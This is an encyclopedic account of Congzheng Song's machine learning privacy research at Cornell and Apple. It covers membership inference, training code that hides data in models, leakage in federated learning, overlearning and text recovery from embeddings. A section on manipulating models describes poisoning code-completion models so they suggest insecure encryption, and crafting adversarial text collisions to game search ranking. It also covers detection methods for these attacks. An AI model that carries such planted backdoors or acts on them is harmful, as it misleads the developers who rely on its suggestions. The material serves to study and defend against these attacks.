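# Congzheng Song: machine learning privacy research at Cornell and Apple

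## Education, career and collaborators

Congzheng Song is a computer scientist who works on privacy in machine learning. Song earned a PhD at Cornell University, on its Cornell Tech campus in New York City, with the security researcher Vitaly Shmatikov. Song is now a researcher and engineer at Apple, working on private federated learning, which trains a shared model across many people's devices while their raw data stays on those devices.

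Many machine learning models are trained on personal data such as photographs, search queries, health records and messages typed on phones. A trained model can retain traces of this data, and someone with access to the model can sometimes recover them. Song's Cornell papers, nearly all of them co-written, provided some of the early measurements of how much leaks. The later papers, from Apple, address how a company can learn from its customers' devices while limiting what it learns about each customer.

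### From Emory to Apple

Song earned a bachelor's degree at Emory University in Atlanta and worked there on applied deep learning projects with Ymir Vigfusson and Lee Cooper. The work with Cooper led to a 2016 workshop paper and a 2017 article in *Scientific Reports*, both on predicting cancer patients' outcomes from genomic data. A study with Vigfusson used mobile phone traces to examine how people's behaviour changes when they fall ill. It did not appear until 2021, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, with Song fourth of ten authors. These projects were not privacy research, although they used highly sensitive data.

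Song's privacy work starts in 2017, with papers at two of the main computer security conferences. Reza Shokri, Marco Stronati, Song and Shmatikov presented a paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy on membership inference, which means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. The paper won the Caspar Bowden Award, a prize for research on privacy technology, in 2018. Two papers received the award that year, according to NUS Computing's *Assistant Professor Reza Shokri wins prestigious award for privacy research* (2018), a notice from the school in Singapore where Shokri taught. Song, Thomas Ristenpart and Shmatikov presented the other 2017 paper, on models that memorize their training data, at the ACM's security conference, CCS.

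Song and Shokri continued to collaborate. Both were on the team behind Chiron, a 2018 design for online services that train models for customers while protecting their data, and the two wrote a 2020 paper on membership together. Song also worked with Luca Melis, Emiliano De Cristofaro and Shmatikov to study what leaks from the updates that participants exchange in federated learning. That paper appeared at the IEEE symposium in 2019, and Melis and Song share equal credit for it.

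Song interned at the machine learning company Petuum in the summer of 2019, at Google Brain (then one of Google's AI research groups) that autumn, and at Amazon in the summer of 2020. The Petuum internship probably led to a paper on assigning diagnosis codes to medical text, a topic unlike those of Song's other publications. Song wrote it with Petuum's founder Eric Xing and three others.

That paper was one of five conference papers Song published in 2020, Song's busiest year. Song and Shmatikov wrote about overlearning, the tendency of models to learn to recognize sensitive attributes that nobody trained them to recognize. Song and Ananth Raghunathan measured what text embeddings reveal about the original text. Alexander Rush, who works on language processing at Cornell Tech, joined Song and Shmatikov for a paper on fooling models that compare texts. Roei Schuster and Eran Tromer worked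 with Song and Shmatikov on a paper about code completion.

Song's papers list a Cornell address as late as November 2020 and an Apple address from 2022, so the move to Apple presumably happened between those dates. The first author of the earliest Apple paper, from March 2022, is Eugene Bagdasaryan, who had also written with Shmatikov. Filip Granqvist, Kunal Talwar and Mona Chitnis are frequent co-authors on the later Apple papers.

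dblp's *Congzheng Song*, an entry in a computer science bibliography last updated in February 2026, has no thesis in it but does give a fair idea of the output. It contains fifteen conference papers from 2017 to 2025. Song is first author of nine, and Shmatikov is a co-author of seven. In this field the first place usually goes to whoever did most of the work, and a supervisor tends to come last.

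### The basic terms

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The language model GPT-2 has over 100 million of them. Training means running many examples, called the training data, through the function and adjusting the parameters so that the outputs move closer to the desired ones. After training, the developer can delete the data and keep only the parameters. Much of Song's Cornell work studies how much of the data the parameters retain. Memorization means that a model retains specific examples, beyond the general patterns it was meant to learn.

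An attacker's chances depend on how much access they have to the model. Black-box access lets them send inputs and see the outputs, as any customer of an online service can, while white-box access also lets them read the parameters. An attack that works with black-box access is more worrying because far more people can try it.

Between input and output, a neural network computes intermediate lists of numbers, and each such list is a representation of the input. An embedding is a representation that a developer means to reuse for other tasks, such as search or classification. Suppose a model f turns text a into the list f(a) and text b into f(b). A program can then compare the two texts by comparing the lists, often by cosine similarity:

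cos(f(a), f(b)) = f(a) · f(b) / (‖f(a)‖ ‖f(b)‖)

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A search engine can rank documents this way without matching any words.

In federated learning, the training data never leaves its owners' devices. A server sends out the current parameters, each device adjusts them slightly using its own data, and the server combines the adjustments and starts another round. The term in older papers is collaborative learning. A Data Science Central article by researchers who wrote the 2017 membership inference paper gives the example of millions of smartphones jointly training a predictive keyboard on what their users type. The weak point is that each device computes its adjustment from its owner's data.

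Differential privacy addresses that weakness with a guarantee about probabilities. Take a computation M that involves some randomness, and two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The chance of any given result stays nearly the same whether or not a person takes part. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how close the two chances must be. One person's data can raise the probability of a result by about 10% at ε = 0.1, by a factor of 2.7 at ε = 1, and by a factor of 22,000 at ε = 10, where the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. In membership inference, if δ is zero and ε is 1, an observer who starts at even odds on whether someone's data was included can never be more than 73% confident that it was.

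The δ (delta) is an allowance for failure and must be tiny. A computation that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's whole record meets the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so practitioners keep δ well below 1/n. Training usually meets the guarantee by capping how much any one person can change the parameters and then adding random noise. The noise reduces accuracy. Private federated learning adds this protection to federated learning.

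### Two papers on manipulating models

At Cornell, Song also worked on attacks that make a model give wrong answers. In a 2018 manuscript, Song and Shmatikov attacked software that reads text from images. Two later papers covered attacks on models that compare texts and models that write code.

*Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) studied models that score whether two texts are similar in meaning. Search engines use such scores to rank documents, and question-and-answer sites can use them to merge duplicates. A semantic collision is a pair of unrelated texts that a model scores as similar. Earlier research had concentrated on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so slightly that their meaning stays the same but the model's answer changes. With white-box access, the researchers found collisions for leading models in four tasks. In the search test, they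 inserted colliding text into news articles that the system had ranked between 900th and 1000th for a query. The median article rose to around tenth place, and an article could move from 1000th into the top three. In a chat test, where the model picks a reply from a list, the irrelevant text ranked first 99% of the time.

The most effective collisions read as gibberish, so Song and co-authors tried filtering text by perplexity, a measure of how improbable it is under a language model. A threshold that caught 90% of the gibberish also removed at most about 5% of genuine text. Against more fluent collisions, the filter helps a search engine somewhat but a chat system very little. On the chat data and one of two sets of paraphrases, catching 90% of the fluent collisions also removed more than 90% of genuine text. In news search the loss was only 14%, and the fluent collisions were also much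 weaker there, lifting 12% of articles into the top ten, compared with half for gibberish.

There is a further limit, which is access. Collisions made for one model worked on another roughly 40% to 70% of the time when both models grew out of the same pretrained base. When the bases differed, none worked. An outsider would therefore need the target model or a close relative of it. I̶n̶

 2020 that was less of an obstacle than it sounds, since the models in the search, chat and summarization tests were all public downloads.

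The other paper, *You Autocomplete Me*, concerns code completion, the feature of programming editors that suggests what to type next. The models behind this feature learn from public code repositories, to which anyone can contribute. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when someone adds tampered files to this training data, an attack known as data poisoning. Song was the second of four authors, after Schuster and before Tromer and Shmatikov. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2021.

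One test involved the choice of an encryption mode. Before the attack, a completion system built on GPT-2 never ranked ECB, an outdated mode that reveals patterns in the data it encrypts, as its first suggestion. After training on a collection that included tampered files, it always did. Pythia, the design behind a Microsoft editor extension, was more resistant. It never ranked ECB first, though it ranked an obsolete version of a web security protocol first in about 40% of cases. The attack could also target particular projects, but only imprecisely when it relied on tampered training files alone. The GPT-2 system then ranked ECB first in about half the cases in the targeted projects and in 22% of cases elsewhere. General accuracy hardly changed, so an ordinary quality check would have missed the problem.

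Schuster and colleagues judged the existing defences largely ineffective. Even with the attacker's own files as a guide, two detectors that search a model's representations for anomalies flagged between 18% and 90% of the legitimate files, depending on the case, and often missed many of the tampered ones. Fine-pruning, which removes the least active parts of a network and retrains the rest on data the defender trusts, did better. It almost eliminated insecure top suggestions from the GPT-2 system, but some remained in Pythia. It also reduced accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points for GPT-2 and up to 6.9 for Pythia. The researchers considered these losses significant for a completion product, though a company that cared about security might well accept the 2.3-point loss.

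Coding models have changed enormously since then but still have this weakness. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) poisoned newer open models, including CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, and describe effective defences as still limited. Their scanner needs only black-box access, and it distinguished poisoned models from clean ones with more than 97% accuracy across 117 models. The defender has to name in advance the kinds of security flaw to look for, and the team tested three. Because the researchers poisoned the models themselves, the figures don't measure how often anyone does so in practice. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) also treat these models as vulnerable, and they trace bad suggestions back to the files responsible. They cite the work of Schuster, Song,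 Tromer and Shmatikov as an early attack that standard scanning tools could often catch, and note that later attacks are harder to detect.

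## What models retain about their training data

Song's first privacy papers examined what someone can learn about a model's training data from the finished model.

Someone may use a model to find out whether its training data included a particular record or any data from a particular person. Both are yes-or-no questions, and whoever asks them already has the record or some of the person's texts. Recovering the training data itself is more serious because it gives an outsider data they did not have. A model can be vulnerable to one of these attacks but not another.

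### Was this record in the training data?

Learning that a record was in a model's training data can do harm even though the attacker already has the record. If researchers train a dosage model only on patients with a certain disease, an attacker who learns that someone's record was in the training data also learns that the person has the disease. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), the paper from the 2017 IEEE symposium, uses an example of this kind to explain why membership matters.

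The researchers measured only what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else. They deliberately left aside a broader idea of privacy that would also rule out inferences about people who never contributed data, because no useful model can prevent such inferences. For example, a model that links visible traits to a genetic risk lets people draw conclusions about anyone with those traits.

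Their attack works on classifiers, which take a record and return a probability for each possible class. These probabilities tend to look different for records from the training data, usually more confident and more often right. But the size of the difference varies from model to model, and an attacker with black-box access has no known members to compare against. The researchers invented shadow training to get around this:

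1. The attacker gathers or makes up records that resemble the target model's training data.
2. The attacker trains several shadow models on parts of this data, if possible with the same online service that trained the target. A shadow model imitates the target, but the attacker knows exactly what was in its training data.
3. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of other records, and labels the outputs "in" or "out".
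4. The attacker trains another model, the attack model, to tell the "in" outputs from the "out" outputs.

The attacker then queries the target with the record in question and passes the answer to the attack model.

The team tested the attack on prediction services from Google and Amazon, which trained models for customers without revealing how. One task used the purchase histories of 10,000 shoppers, each a list of 600 products marked as bought or not, to sort the shoppers into 100 styles. Precision was the share of records the attack labeled as training data that actually were. Half of the records in the test came from the training data, so guessing would give a precision of 50%. Median precision across the 100 styles was 94% for Google's model and 74% for Amazon's in its default configuration, and the attack identified nearly all the training records in the test.

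Much of this comes from overfitting, which means that a model fits its training examples much better than it fits new ones. The attack looks for exactly that difference. The results for Google-trained models show the pattern:

| Data | Classes | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 2 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% |
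| Purchases | 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Purchases | 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Purchases | 50 | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| Purchases | 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Texas hospital stays | 100 | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

When a model's training and test accuracies are close, the attack is no better than guessing. The number of classes also matters, since a model with 100 classes gives the attack many more numbers to work with. Overfitting doesn't explain all of the leakage. Amazon's default model had a wider accuracy gap (94% against 47%) than Google's on the same purchase data but leaked less, which Shokri and colleagues attribute to the model's type and structure.

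The attack still worked without any real data. The researchers queried Google's model about 156 times to generate each artificial shopper record, then trained shadow models on those records. Precision stayed at 90%, but the attack now found only about half of the training set's members.

The test with equal numbers of members and non-members flatters the attack, however. Let π be the share of members among the records an attacker checks, R the share of members that the attack catches and F the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Then

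precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The results for the Google purchase model imply that the attack correctly identifies 99% of training records and wrongly flags about 7% of other records. Its precision is 94% when half the tested records come from the training data, but drops to about 13% when only one in a hundred does. The attack is therefore much more reliable when the attacker already suspects that a particular person is in the training data than when the attacker searches a whole population.

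One defence, returning only the most likely class without probabilities, cut the attack's overall accuracy from 92% to 66% on a purchase model that the team had trained itself. Moderate regularization, a standard technique that penalizes large parameters, lowered the attack's accuracy to 77% and also raised the model's accuracy on new shoppers from 66% to 72%. Stronger regularization nearly stopped the attack, but on the hospital data it cut the model's accuracy from 55% to 35%. Shokri and colleagues argued that the companies running these services should warn customers about leakage and consider it when choosing a model.

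### Training code that hides data in a model

With membership inference, an attacker learns only whether a record they already have was in the training data. In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017), Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov showed that whoever writes the training code can deliberately make a model store the records themselves.

Many organizations train models with code that they did not write and do not fully understand. A company might run such code on confidential documents, using a secure platform that cuts the code off from the network and afterwards erases everything except the model. The code's author never sees the documents or the training. But if the company later publishes the model or lets people query it, the data can leak through the model, even though the platform worked as intended.

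Malicious code can hide training documents in a neural network because such networks usually have more parameters than their task needs. Many settings of those parameters do the job about equally well, and the code can steer training towards one that also encodes the documents. The customer's usual checks, which are accuracy on held-back data and the gap between that and accuracy on the training data, come out normal. An attacker with white-box access can then read the hidden data out of the parameters, while one with black-box access can send in prepared inputs and piece the data together from the answers.

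In one white-box test, a text classifier leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents with no loss of accuracy. In a black-box test, the researchers reconstructed 17 complete face images from a model that classified faces by gender, although each answer revealed only one bit.

All of this leakage is deliberate, so it shows how much training data a model can store but little about how much an honestly trained model leaks. Song and colleagues wrote that ordinary deep networks were not known to leak specific training data. But by 2021 Nicholas Carlini and others had shown that GPT-2 could reproduce, word for word, passages of its training data that no one had planted, as Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski recount in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2026).

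In *Membership Encoding for Deep Learning* (2020), Song and Shokri deliberately encoded in a model which records it was trained on, a smaller secret than the records themselves. They presented the technique both as a risk and as a possible watermark that a model's owner could use to prove ownership.

### A test for users

In *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models* (2019), Song and Shmatikov turned membership inference into a tool that ordinary people might use. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right to know how organizations process their data. People who suspect that a company trained a model on their messages can rarely see the training data, but they can often query the model.

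The researchers assumed that the auditor has only black-box access and receives a ranked list of words without probabilities. They also chose models that did not overfit in the usual sense. The question now concerns a person, which helps the auditor, who can pool evidence from many sentences.

An auditor can test whether a user's data helped train an English-to-French translation model by checking how the model ranks the words in the user's translations. In the paper's example, the user's data includes "I love you" with the translation "Je t'aime". The auditor submits the English sentence, and the model ranks every word in its French vocabulary for each position in the translation. "Je" ranks second at its position and "t'aime" ranks 213th. The auditor records these ranks, does the same for the user's other sentences, and makes a histogram of how many ranks fall into each of a fixed set of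 ranges. A classifier then predicts from the histogram whether the user was in the training data. The auditor has trained it beforehand on histograms from ten shadow models, whose users are known.

Even a rank of 213 can help show whether a model trained on a text. Common words appear in everyone's text, so the model learns general patterns for them and ranks them about the same in training sentences and new ones. A rare word appears in few contexts. If the model trained on one of them, it ranks the word far higher there than in an unfamiliar sentence, though often still not near the top. The model's top prediction therefore stays the same, and so does its measured accuracy. In the Reddit comments used in the research, the most frequent 20% of words made up 87% of the training text, so rare words hardly affect overall accuracy. The audit worked even though the Reddit model was slightly more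 accurate on new comments (21%) than on its training data (18%).

Song and Shmatikov reported most results as AUC, the probability that a test scores a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. With 300 users in the training data, the full ranked vocabulary and unlimited queries, AUC was 1 for word prediction, translation and film dialogue. A single query gave an AUC between 0.8 and 0.9 if the auditor chose the user's text with the rarest words, and eight such queries gave nearly 1. The shadow models did not need similar data, and chat logs from technical support worked well enough for auditing a model of film dialogue.

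The method has practical limits. AUC was still close to 0.9 with 4,000 users in the training data, but performance fell more sharply at 10,000, and the researchers did not expect the method to work with many more. It also needs the model to return a long list of words. When the Reddit model returned only its top five, AUC was 0.57, so a phone keyboard with three suggestions would reveal almost nothing. The translation model leaked more, with an AUC of 0.79 when it returned a single word per position.

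The audit did no better than chance against a model trained with differential privacy (ε of about 4.1) on data from 5,000 Reddit users. That model predicted 15% of words correctly, compared with 20% for an ordinary model trained on data from just 100 users, and it almost never predicted a rare word.

### Which findings hold for large language models

The audited models were one-layer recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time. Large language models train on far more text, usually going through it only once, so each document affects them less. Starting in 2023, several papers nevertheless reported membership inference on such models with AUC of up to about 0.8.

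Many of those successes came from flawed test sets. The researchers had not trained the models, so they had to guess which texts were in the training data. They typically treated older texts as members and texts from after the model's training cutoff as non-members. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, tested six such datasets, used in more than ten papers, with a simple classifier based on word counts, which did not use the model at all. It often beat the published attacks, so those attacks may have been detecting the age of a text. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, found that mismatched test sets can shift an attack's AUC by up to 0.42. This criticism does not apply to the 2017 and 2019 papers, which drew members and non-members at random from the same data.

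The 2017 result for single records mostly does not hold for large models in their main training when the test sets are carefully built. Shi and colleagues ran 18 attacks on open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the best average AUC was 0.68. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) favored the attacker by training more than 4,000 reference models, a compute-intensive method derived from shadow training, but the AUC still stayed below 0.7 in ordinary conditions. They credit Song and Shmatikov with the first use of such reference models on language models, but warn that findings from such small networks do not transfer to today's models.

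In the cleanest experiment, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues repeated the last 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip, and compared the result with the official model, which was not trained on the inserted documents. Even with this ideal reference, which no outsider would have, the AUC for documents inserted once was 0.767, and a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members identified only 3.8% of members. Short, formulaic texts were easier to detect. With a threshold set on similar posts, the test identified 52% of those from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer network.

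Later experiments have supported the link between overfitting and leakage. Hayes and colleagues trained one small model once on a body of text and another twice on half of it. AUC was 0.62 for the first model and 0.74 for the second. In the OLMo experiment, the share of scientific papers identified at the same 1% error rate rose from 6% after one exposure to 79% after eight, though there were only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition.

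Repetition also makes fine-tuning risky, because fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, often in several passes. Ilić and colleagues' attack on a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 reached an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 on two of three datasets. On one of them, it caught 83% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, but only 1.5% when the fine-tuning used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small number of added parameters. The 2017 attack is therefore a much greater concern for a company that fine-tunes a model on customer emails than for the developer of the original model.

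Their method partly resembles the 2019 audit. It looks only at places where the model's top prediction is wrong and checks whether fine-tuning has still raised the probability of the correct word. The "t'aime" at rank 213 would be such a place. Rare words still seem to matter, since Hayes and colleagues found that texts with more unusual vocabulary tend to be easier to identify. Song and Shmatikov's expectation that deeper models would memorize more has had mixed support. Larger models are more exposed when the amount of training data stays fixed, but the trend disappears when the data grows with the model.

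Pooling evidence, the other idea behind the 2019 audit, works well. With 13 matched pairs of documents, Banaei and colleagues could detect training on a collection 80% of the time, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. This requires a very close reference model. With an earlier public version of OLMo as the reference, the number of pairs needed rises to 87. The collections were also sets of separate documents, not one person's writing, so the comparison with auditing a user is loose. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) treats single documents and collections as separate problems, and objects that existing tests for collections assume the documents are independent of each other. Messages written by one person don't meet that assumption.

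*Uncovering the Tells* (2026) describes a black-box audit that does not need a model's probabilities. It records only whether the model predicts a chosen word exactly, and it did better than earlier black-box methods on 19 open models.

Success at membership inference is weak evidence that anyone can recover the text. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack of Hayes and colleagues most confidently marked as training data, 713 were in the training set. The researchers could not extract any of them with meaningful probability. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% probability.

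The false-positive rate is the main difficulty in using an audit in a dispute. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that nobody can measure this rate properly after a model has been trained, because doing so requires a fair sample of the model's behavior on comparable texts it did not train on. This is a serious objection to the 2019 proposal. Song and Shmatikov could check their error rates because they had trained the target models themselves, but a user auditing a company's model could not.

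One way to get evidence that a model was trained on particular texts is to mark them before publication. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) give an author K random marks made of invisible characters. The author hides one in the texts before publishing them and keeps the rest unused. If a model later reproduces the hidden mark more readily than the unused ones, the result is unlikely to be chance. If the hidden mark must rank among the top k to count as proof, the false-positive rate is at most k/K. In tests on fine-tuned models, the method detected 96.7% of cases with no false positives. It doesn't work for texts that are already public, and the researchers did not consider trainers who deliberately remove the marks.

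In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the use of data already in circulation by comparing the general wording and content of a model's output with those of the dataset. They first showed that an ordinary membership test can mislead. When they fine-tuned a model on real conversations between patients and doctors, the test pointed to a set of synthetic conversations instead, apparently because the synthetic text was simpler and easier to predict. Their own method identified the right source even after paraphrasing. They warn that the same fingerprints could help an attacker extract private data.

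## What models reveal beyond their task

Song and co-authors found that models often learn information their task doesn't require, such as the identity of people in photographs the model only has to sort by gender. They also found that outsiders can extract this information from the numbers the models compute. This undermines the common privacy measure of keeping raw data on a person's device and sending only computed numbers to a server.

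### Shared training updates

In federated learning, participants send updates to a shared model. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) studied what one participant can learn about the others' data from these updates. The attacker needs no special access, because every participant receives the current model in each round. By subtracting the previous version and their own contribution, the attacker gets the combined updates of everyone else.

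Text models leak some information directly. Their first layer stores a row of numbers for each word in the vocabulary, and a training step changes only the rows for words in the current batch of examples. The changed rows therefore reveal the words in a participant's batch. This also makes membership inference easy when batches are small.

The other layers leak less directly. Suppose a layer multiplies its input features h by a table of weights W. Training adjusts W using the gradient of the error E:

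∂E/∂W = (∂E/∂(Wh)) · hᵀ

The gradient contains features that the model computed from private data, multiplied by an error term. To exploit this, the attacker gathers examples with and without some property, such as photos of people with and without glasses. The attacker computes the updates each group would produce, trains a classifier to tell the two sets of updates apart, and applies it to other participants' updates.

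In one experiment, two participants trained a gender classifier on a public set of face photos. The attacker could distinguish batches containing only photos of Black people from other batches with an AUC of 1.0, although race and gender were almost uncorrelated in the data (−0.005). The attack could also detect when a particular person started to appear in someone's photos.

The attack weakens as more participants join, because the attacker sees only the sum of their updates. On the face photos, AUC fell to about 0.8 with 12 participants and lower with more. Some online reviewers remained easy to identify among 30 participants, probably because they used unusual combinations of words. In a harder test, each participant trained on all their data before sharing a result, and the attack detected two of the four faces tested. Even a successful attacker may not know whose data has the property.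 The findings are therefore more worrying for a handful of hospitals training a model together than for a phone keyboard with millions of users.

Simple defences did little. When participants shared only 10% of their updates, the AUC for inferring where a text's author came from dropped from 0.93 to 0.84. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, made the attack stronger. Differential privacy for each participant's whole dataset would limit all these attacks in theory, but Melis and colleagues could not get a model to train that way with up to 30 participants. The method needs thousands, because the noise it adds matters less with more participants. Song's later work at Apple deals with systems of that size.

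### Overlearning

Trained models can also reveal sensitive attributes unrelated to their task. Song and Shmatikov (2019) attribute this to overlearning in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, which they presented in 2020. They considered systems that split a model between a phone and a server. The phone runs the first part and sends the resulting representation to the server, which runs the rest without seeing the photo or text.

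An attacker who sees the representation can train a second model to infer things from it, using their own labeled examples and black-box access to the first part of the model. One test model classified faces by gender with 98.77% accuracy. From its last internal representation, the attack identified which of 500 people was in the photo 33.65% of the time, compared with 1.42% for always guessing the most common person. Very little of this comes from the gender answer itself, because an answer with two possible values can at most double the success rate of the best guess, here to 2.84%.

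Overlearning can extend to groups that are missing from the training data. The researchers trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then tried to infer which of four racial groups new faces belonged to. Accuracy was 61% to 62%, about the same as for a model with mixed training data, while guessing gave 42.5%. The early layers of a gender classifier closely resembled those of models trained to recognize race or identity, which suggests that early layers learn general visual features whatever the task.

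Developers can try to remove an attribute from a representation, which is known as censoring. In adversarial censoring, the developer trains a simulated attacker D alongside the model. An encoder E turns the input x into a representation, a classifier C predicts the task label y from it, and D tries to predict the sensitive attribute s:

min over E, C; max over D: average of [γ · log p_D(s | E(x)) − log p_C(y | E(x))]

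The encoder and classifier learn to do the task while making D, the simulated attacker, fail, and γ sets how much weight D's failure gets. Information-theoretic censoring instead penalizes the information that the representation carries about the sensitive attribute and about the input in general, without simulating an attacker.

The results varied widely:

| Task and attribute to hide | Censoring | Task accuracy | Accuracy of inferring the attribute | Guessing the attribute |
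|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of a Twitter user; author | None | 76.22% | 38.46% | 6.93% |
| | Adversarial | 57.97% | 34.27% | |
| Gender of a face; identity | None | 98.77% | 33.65% | 1.42% |
| | Adversarial | 97.90% | 30.23% | |
| | Information-theoretic | 97.66% | 10.61% | |
| Indoor or outdoor scene (Places365); scene type | None | 91.41% | 31.03% | 1.37% |
| | Adversarial | 90.84% | 12.56% | |
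| | Information-theoretic | 89.82% | 2.29% | |

Censoring ruined the model on Twitter and left most of the leak. On Places365, the information-theoretic method almost eliminated the leak and lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. The remaining 2.29% is no more than the indoor-or-outdoor answer alone could reveal. The researchers also built a "de-censoring" attack, which makes a censored representation more like an uncensored one, but it raised the leak only to 3.10%.

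The paper's abstract calls overlearning "intrinsic for some tasks", while its conclusion says only that it may be. The evidence better supports the conclusion's wording. The Places365 result shows that a model can do its task well without revealing much about a particular attribute. The Twitter result shows that one method failed on one task, and the researchers reported no results for the information-theoretic method on text. These few failures show that a developer can't count on censoring, but they don't prove that no method would work.

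Censoring also requires the developer to choose the attributes in advance and have examples of them in the training data. It mainly protects the layer where it is applied, so someone who has the whole model can build on another layer. Song and Shmatikov tested this by reusing the early layers of their models to predict the sensitive attribute, with a new dataset 2% to 10% the size of the original. This beat training from scratch by 7 to 13 percentage points at identifying Twitter authors, but gave no consistent benefit on health records. Moderate censoring of the face model's first layer removed almost all of the advantage and lowered gender accuracy by 1.7 points, while a stronger setting lowered it by 45 points.

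### Recovering text from embeddings

In work done at Google Brain, Song and Raghunathan tested how much of a sentence someone could recover from its embedding, a list of numbers that may seem safer to share than the text itself (*Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, 2020). Their black-box attack runs a large collection of other sentences through the embedding model and trains a second model to predict a sentence's words from its embedding.

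The attacks recovered roughly 50% to 70% of the words in a sentence, though not their order. The highest F1 score, a measure that penalizes both missed words and wrong ones, was 74%, for embeddings from ALBERT, a Google language model. The score was still 72% when the attacker trained only on Wikipedia and the target sentences came from books, so an attacker does not need texts similar to the victim's.

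Embeddings also revealed who wrote a sentence. With 10 to 50 labeled sentences per author, a simple classifier identified authors 1.5 to 3 times as accurately as earlier methods of recognizing writing style. This is probably because the embedding models learn to place sentences from the same passage close together, and those sentences usually have the same author.

The proposed defence was adversarial training, the same idea as adversarial censoring. It reduced word recovery by 30% and author identification by 80%. Hiding authorship hardly affected performance on four standard language tests, while hiding the words lowered it more. The 80% reduction looks much better than the Twitter result, where the same approach barely reduced author identification. The attackers may explain part of the difference, since the Twitter test used a neural network with a large labeled dataset and this one used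 a simple classifier with at most 50 sentences per author.

Three years later, a team including two of Song's former co-authors, Shmatikov and Rush, recovered whole passages from embeddings. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced Vec2Text, which guesses a text, embeds the guess, and repeatedly corrects it by comparing its embedding with the target. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly (a token is a word or part of one). With an OpenAI embedding model, exact recovery fell from 61% for passages of about 32 tokens to 8% for passages averaging 81. Vec2Text also recovered 89% of the full names in short extracts from hospital notes, where the patient names were invented. Morris and colleagues concluded that embeddings need the same protection as raw text, "technically and perhaps legally".

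Since then, attackers have come to need less access. Vec2Text requires a large training set and repeated queries to the embedding model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes a newer attack, Zero2Text, that needs only the queries. The paper's own method uses the documents a search system returns to identify which of several known embedding models the system uses, so keeping the model's name secret is weak protection.

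*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), by Jha, Zhang and colleagues, again including Shmatikov, extracted information from embeddings without using the original model. The method translated embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one, using a large collection of embeddings from each but no matching pairs. The translations revealed things like the topic of an email, but much less than the full text. They were less reliable on unfamiliar material. For medical records, the translated embedding was closest to the correct one between 1% and 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models.

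Text can still be recovered from commercial embeddings. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, used Vec2Text on texts of 60 to 80 characters embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Ignoring capitalization, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts exactly, but only 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets. The health prompts may be easier to reconstruct because many start with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". None were patient records. These results don't show that newer embeddings are safer than those of 2023, because this attack made at most five corrections per text, while the strongest 2023 version made up to 50 and used a wider search.

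Adding noise to embeddings is the most obvious defence. Morris and colleagues found that a small amount cut their reconstruction score to 13% of its original value while search quality fell by only 2%, but they had not trained their attack on noisy embeddings. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that search tolerates only very small changes. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, concentrate the noise in the parts of an embedding that carry information a user wants to hide, such as names or illnesses. Their method leaked less and kept embeddings more useful than two methods that spread noise evenly, but, as with censoring, someone has to decide in advance what is sensitive.

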